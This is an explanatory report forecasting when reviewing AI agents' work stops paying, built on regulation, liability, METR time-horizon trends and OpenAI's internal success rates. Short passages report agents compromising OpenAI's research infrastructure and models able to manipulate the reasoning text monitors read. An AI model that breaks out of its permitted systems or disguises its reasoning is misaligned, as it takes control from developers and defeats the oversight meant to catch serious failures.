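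These duties do not generally require anyone to check every result. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, a company could keep a trained supervisor on duty and still let many results take effect unchecked.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. The law might therefore require a person to take part in such decisions even if an agent is accurate enough to make them alone.

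Under the AI Act's original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay would have little effect on current agent use overall, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, and most of it falls outside the high-risk categories.

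Liability affects a much wider range of work because it determines who pays for a failure. If a company has to compensate its customers and can't recover the money from the agent's developer or an insurer, it bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to keep reviewing the agent's work. To recover any of the money, the company usually has to show what went wrong.

In a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an AI agent had caused an incident, although 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident involving agents within a year (cited in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose sells protection against such incidents, and the 97% figure may reflect leaders' worries more than the actual risk.

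Poor records can also lead a company to stop reviewing its agent's work too early. If a customer can't show that the agent caused the damage, the company escapes part of the cost and may be less careful. Better logs would make companies more cautious in such cases. Where a company already bears the loss, better logs could make it easier to stop reviewing, because insurers could price the risk.

### Restrictions after failures

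On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

Restricting one model may not reduce the total amount of agent work for long. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. A company that loses confidence in its best agent can similarly switch to an older one instead of returning to human labour.

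Agents may also become harder to monitor as they improve. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less dependable, because advanced models can manipulate that text and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

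Companies that want to stop human review will often need automated monitoring to replace it. If monitoring gets worse while success rates rise, average results will improve but rare, serious failures will become harder to catch. People may then have to keep reviewing work where such failures would be very expensive. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and still plans for people to supervise it.

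## How can the trends be turned into a date, and how wide is the uncertainty?

A forecaster can combine the measurements from the earlier sections in one formula. It counts how many times the time horizon must double before agents are reliable enough at a given task, converts those doublings into months, and adds the time that people take to act:

months to target = D · log₂(L · G / Hₚ) + A

| Input | Meaning | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
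|---|---|---|---|
| L | Human task time of the target, in an employee's hours | 40 hours | The forecaster's choice |
| D | Doubling time | 3.6 or 7 months | METR's November update, as Faisal reports it, or the original trend |
| G | Real-work gap | 33 | Naam, from OpenAI's internal data |
| Hₚ | Benchmark horizon at the required success rate p | 7.3 hours at 80% | A 50% horizon of 40 hours and a horizon ratio of 5.5 |
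| A | Adoption lag | 0 | No measured value |

The horizon at any success rate follows from the 50% horizon H₅₀ and the horizon ratio ρ:

Hₚ = H₅₀ / ρᵏ, where k = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln 4

The value of k is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 1 at 80% and 3.3 at 99%. If A is 0 and the formula gives a negative number of months, agents have already passed the threshold.

The success rate an agent needs before it can work without review depends on what a failure costs. For a 40-hour task, a review by someone who earns $50 an hour costs about $540. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of failures. If an uncaught failure loses about $3,400, review costs more than it saves once the agent's success rate passes 80%. If the loss is $67,500, the threshold rises to 99%. Since 40 hours of work costs $2,000 at the same wage, an 80% threshold suits a task where a failure wastes little more than the work itself.

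The adoption lag is the hardest input to estimate. Part of it is the time a supervisor needs to collect evidence that the agent is reliable. Showing that an agent succeeds more than 98.75% of the time takes about 240 successes in a row, which would take 24 weeks for a team that delegates ten week-long tasks every week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the team might have to restart the count with a new model before finishing the first. The lag can also be negative. If people stop reviewing an agent's work when its success rate reaches 50% instead of 80%, they stop nine months early, assuming task length doubles every 3.6 months.

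### A 40-hour task, worked through

In the horizons that tdo quotes, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 7.3 hours. Its 80% horizon must double 2.5 times to reach 40 hours on benchmark tasks. On real work, the gap of 33 makes a 40-hour task as hard as a 1,320-hour benchmark task, so the 80% horizon must grow 182-fold, which takes 7.5 doublings.

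The dates below count from 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

| Success rate and kind of task | Doublings | D = 3.6 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, benchmark tasks | 2.5 | 9 months (August 2027) | 17 months (April 2028) |
| 80%, real work | 7.5 | 27 months (February 2029) | 53 months (April 2031) |
| 99%, benchmark tasks (extrapolated beyond the data) | 8.2 | 29 months (April 2029) | 57 months (August 2031) |
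| 99%, real work (extrapolated beyond the data) | 13.2 | 48 months (November 2030) | 92 months (July 2034) |

The 40-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time are already the newest measurements. Replacing the ratio of 5.5 with 5.2, the best estimate when all models share one slope, makes the 80% dates only nine days earlier at the faster rate.

The October data on OpenAI's delegated tasks can replace both the benchmark horizon and the gap. They give an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work, which must double 7.2 times to reach 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen 26 months after October, in December 2028, two months before the date in the table.

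The real-work rows depend on a very long extrapolation. For agents to succeed at 80% of real 40-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on benchmark tasks would have to reach 40 × 33 × 5.5 = 7,260 hours, or more than three and a half working years. For 99% success, it would have to reach about 375,000 hours, or nearly 190 working years. METR can't test agents on tasks that long, so nobody will be able to confirm from the benchmark alone that agents have reached either level.

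Difficulty may also rise differently with human task time on such long tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian warned. Suppose that beyond 40 hours each doubling of task time added 50% more difficulty than it does now, while agents' ability kept growing at its present pace. The forecast would then lengthen from 27 months to 36.

### A cross-check from real work alone

A second method extrapolates from the success rates that OpenAI measured on its researchers' own tasks, without using the benchmark. On tasks of two to four hours, success without human intervention rose from 23% to 46%. The Rundown AI and EconoTimes both date these measurements to March and October 2026, seven months apart.

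A success rate can't grow in a straight line for long, because it would pass 100%. The usual remedy is to extend the log-odds, which have no upper limit. They rose from −1.21 to −0.16, or about 0.15 a month. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39 and 99% to log-odds of 4.60, so at the same pace:

(1.39 + 0.16) / 0.15 ≈ 10 months to 80%

(4.60 + 0.16) / 0.15 ≈ 32 months to 99%

Agents would reach 80% on these tasks in August 2027 and 99% in June 2029. The second date is again an extrapolation far beyond the data.

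This calculation assumes that researchers delegate the same mix of tasks throughout, but OpenAI's September report indicates that the mix changed. Research and infrastructure code dominated agents' work in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. Agents later succeeded at monitoring work 79% of the time. If a third of the rise in log-odds came from easier tasks, the rise on a fixed mix was 0.10 a month, and an 80% success rate is 15 or 16 months away instead of ten.

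Impossible tasks would also delay the date. If one task in ten can't be done at all, agents must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That takes 13 months, and they can never reach 99% overall.

Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, a faster rise in log-odds than on the shorter tasks. If both rates continued, as this method assumes, the two groups would have equal success, about 87%, in December 2027, and after that agents would do better on the longer tasks. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the two rates must change within about a year.

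### Why the two methods disagree

The formula gives 27 months until 80% success, and the cross-check gives ten. Most of the difference comes from task length, since the formula's estimate is for 40-hour tasks and the cross-check covers tasks of two to four hours. For a task of 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of that range, the formula gives 13 months.

The remaining difference comes from the starting point. A gap of 33 implies that agents now complete about 33% of such tasks, while OpenAI measured 46%. Naam calculated this gap at 80% success. At 50% success it is about 18, so one number doesn't fit the whole curve.

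The two methods give similar rates of improvement if the doubling time is 3.6 months. With that doubling time and a ratio of 5.5, log-odds rise by 0.157 a month, compared with 0.150 in OpenAI's data. A doubling time of seven months implies a monthly rise of only 0.08. OpenAI's figures therefore support the faster benchmark trend on tasks of this length, unless the change in task mix explains much of the rise in its data.

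A forecaster can also extend the real-work data to 40-hour tasks. OpenAI's bands stop at eight hours, but if the October curve held beyond them, agents would succeed at about 13% of 40-hour tasks. The forecast date then depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster assumes will keep changing at its March-to-October pace.

| What continues at the same pace | Months from October 2026 to 80% on 40-hour tasks | Date |
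|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, as on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 18 | April 2028 |
| Log-odds, as on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 22 | August 2028 |
| The 50% horizon, with the slope of the October curve | 36 | October 2029 |
| The 80% horizon, which grew from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes | 135 | January 2038 |

All four rows use the same four percentages, but their dates differ because the success curve became flatter between March and October. Agents improved most on the longest tasks, so methods based on log-odds give early dates. The 80% horizon barely moved because it lies among the short tasks.

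The last row deserves little weight because it would show 39 months instead of 135 if agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%. The first row's date is probably too early, because it requires the success curve to keep flattening. The second row keeps the slope of the October curve, but its date is optimistic because it requires the 50% horizon to double about every three months, faster than the measured five months. The most plausible dates therefore run from August 2028 to October 2029, and the formula's date of February 2029 falls inside that range. This agreement only partly supports the formula, because the formula's real-work gap also comes from OpenAI's data.

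### Which inputs move the date most

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting case assumes a 40-hour task on real work and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives 27 months at 80% success and 48 months at 99%.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Months to 80% | Months to 99% (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 2.9 to 7 months | 22 to 53 | 39 to 92 |
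| Real-work gap | 33 | 6 to 41 | 18 to 28 | 39 to 49 |
| Adoption lag | 0 | 0 to 12 months | 27 to 39 | 48 to 60 |
| 50% horizon today | 40 hours | 92 to 17 hours | 23 to 31 | 43 to 52 |
| Horizon ratio | 5.5 | 3.1 to 10 | 24 to 30 | 38 to 58 |

The doubling time affects the date most because it is multiplied by the number of doublings that remain. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the 27-month forecast by less than three months. The range in the table is wider because it allows for a change in the trend. Its lower end is the doubling time since 2024 on METR's January suite, and its upper end is the original doubling time, which might return if the gains from reinforcement learning run out.

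The trend could also speed up. METR measured progress at Anthropic at 1.9 times its earlier rate. If the doubling time fell by the same factor, from 3.6 months to 1.9, the 27 months would shrink to 14 and the date would move to January 2028. This would count part of the speed-up twice if the 3.6-month figure already includes some of it.

The required success rate affects the date almost as much as the doubling time does, though it reflects a choice about the task, not measurement error. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds ten months to the 27-month estimate, and raising it to 99% adds more than 20. The horizon ratio matters little at 80%, but at 99% changing it from 3.1 to 10 shifts the date by 20 months, because the formula raises the ratio to the power 3.3.

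A constant gap may be the weakest assumption in the calculation, since horizons on OpenAI's tasks have grown more slowly than benchmark horizons. If the gap itself doubles every E months, the doubling time on real work is:

1 / (1/D − 1/E)

If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months (D) and the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles every five, the gap between them doubles about every 13 months (E). Using five months per doubling instead of 3.6 lengthens the forecast from 27 months to 38. If the gap doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, agents would make no progress on real work, and the formula would give no date.

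### Errors that move together

Several of the errors are linked, so combining the worst value of every input would not give a valid pessimistic case.

An error in today's benchmark horizon largely cancels if the forecaster measures the gap against that same horizon. If the true 50% horizon is 17 hours instead of 40, the 80% horizon is also 2.3 times shorter, and the gap between it and OpenAI's internal horizon is 2.3 times smaller. L · G / Hₚ therefore stays the same, and so does the date. The table's range of 23 to 31 months applies only when the gap comes from a separate source.

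The doubling time and the gap are linked because the acceleration Epoch AI found is mainly on tasks a program can check. If companies keep concentrating on checkable tasks, the benchmark horizon will double quickly while the gap widens. If gains on those tasks run out, the doubling time will lengthen but the gap may stop growing. A forecast that combines a short doubling time with a constant gap is therefore too optimistic, and one that combines a long doubling time with a widening gap is probably too pessimistic.

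The 50% horizon and the horizon ratio both depend on the fitted curve, so a forecaster has to take them from the same fit. For Claude Opus 4.6, a separately fitted slope gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and a shared slope gives a ratio of 5.2. Dividing the first by the second gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes, but both fits put it at 1 hour 35 minutes or less. If METR used separate slopes for the reported 40 hours, the worked example contains a similar error of about two months.

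Task length (L) and the gap must be based on the same kind of hours. A gap of 33 fits tasks measured by an employee's time. A freelancer's quotation reflects a newcomer's hours, so an L taken from one needs the smaller gap of 2 to 7. Combining it with a gap of 33 makes the forecast 8 to 15 months too late at the faster doubling time.

Correlation between the doubling time and the number of doublings needed affects the width of the forecast. Suppose the doubling time is uncertain by 30% and the number of doublings by 20%. If the errors are independent, the forecast is uncertain by about 36%, so a forecast of 27 months has a range of 20 to 37 months. If faster doubling tends to go with more doublings needed, with a correlation of one half, the errors partly offset each other and the range narrows to 21 to 34 months.

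### Different dates for different tasks

A single date for all agents would average over kinds of work whose thresholds and gaps differ widely. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but with different absolute horizons. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, so two kinds of work whose horizons differ by a factor of 100 would reach the same success rate two years apart at the faster doubling time and nearly four years apart at the slower one.

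In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the two when it repeated its analysis on video understanding.

The table below therefore gives a range for each kind of task. The early date uses a 3.6-month doubling time and the smaller gap, and the late date uses a seven-month doubling time and the larger gap. All the dates assume no adoption lag. A gap of 6 is OpenAI's gap after assuming that 30% of researchers' requests are impossible.

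| Task | Required success rate | Real-work gap | Review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert old internal reports, 8 hours | 55% | 1 to 6 | Already to March 2027 |
| Change a billing program and compare its output with last year's bills, 8 hours | 60% | 6 to 33 | March 2027 to November 2028 |
| Research or software project with a cheap failure, 40 hours | 80% | 6 to 33 | May 2028 to April 2031 |
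| Change a billing program without that comparison, 8 hours | 99.3% (extrapolated) | 6 to 33 | August 2029 to August 2033 |
| Research or software project with an expensive failure, 40 hours | 99% (extrapolated) | 6 to 33 | February 2030 to July 2034 |
| Work that depends mainly on judgment | Varies | Not measured | No date |

The two billing rows describe the same program, agent and $20,000 loss. A comparison that catches 99% of failures lets so few wrong versions pass that it lowers the required success rate from 99.3% to about 60% and brings the early date forward by 29 months. A company that wants to stop reviewing such work sooner can gain more by building a good test than by waiting two years for AI to improve.

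In this table, the success threshold affects the date more than task length does. The 40-hour project, where failure would do little harm, is forecast more than a year before the eight-hour billing change, which has no test. The order of the rows is more certain than the dates, because a change in the doubling time would move all the dates together.

The last row has no date because there is no reliable trend to extend. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. A forecaster could project the success rate on one kind of judgment task once someone has measured it several times, but dividing a software horizon by 33 would make the date look better supported than it is.

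### OpenAI's target for March 2028

AI companies also announce dates that can look like forecasts of unsupervised work. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. By the company's definition, people direct such a system and give it clearly specified research tasks, and it can complete some that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. A month later, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. Extrapolating to 24-hour tasks gives a success rate of about 17%. These figures are consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows human direction and requires the system to do only some of the tasks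 that take days.

The second goal is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Starting from the October data, the formula gives a rough picture of what agents could do in March 2028. The slower doubling time below was measured on OpenAI's own tasks.

| | October 2026 | March 2028, doubling every 5 months | March 2028, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 2.2 hours | 23 hours | 59 hours |
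| 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks | 16 minutes | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours |

Such agents would complete about half of the tasks that take a researcher three to seven working days, and OpenAI could reasonably call that an automated researcher. But they would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a few hours to a day, so someone would still have to check most of the longer work. The target is therefore compatible with the forecast that, even when a failure costs little, reviewing 40-hour projects stops being worthwhile only between May 2028 and April 2031.

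OpenAI may also keep people involved for reasons the formula leaves out. People still set its research priorities and decide whether to train larger models or release them, and the company says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In such decisions, the harm from a single failure could far outweigh the savings from skipping review, so the required success rate would be too close to 100% to measure.
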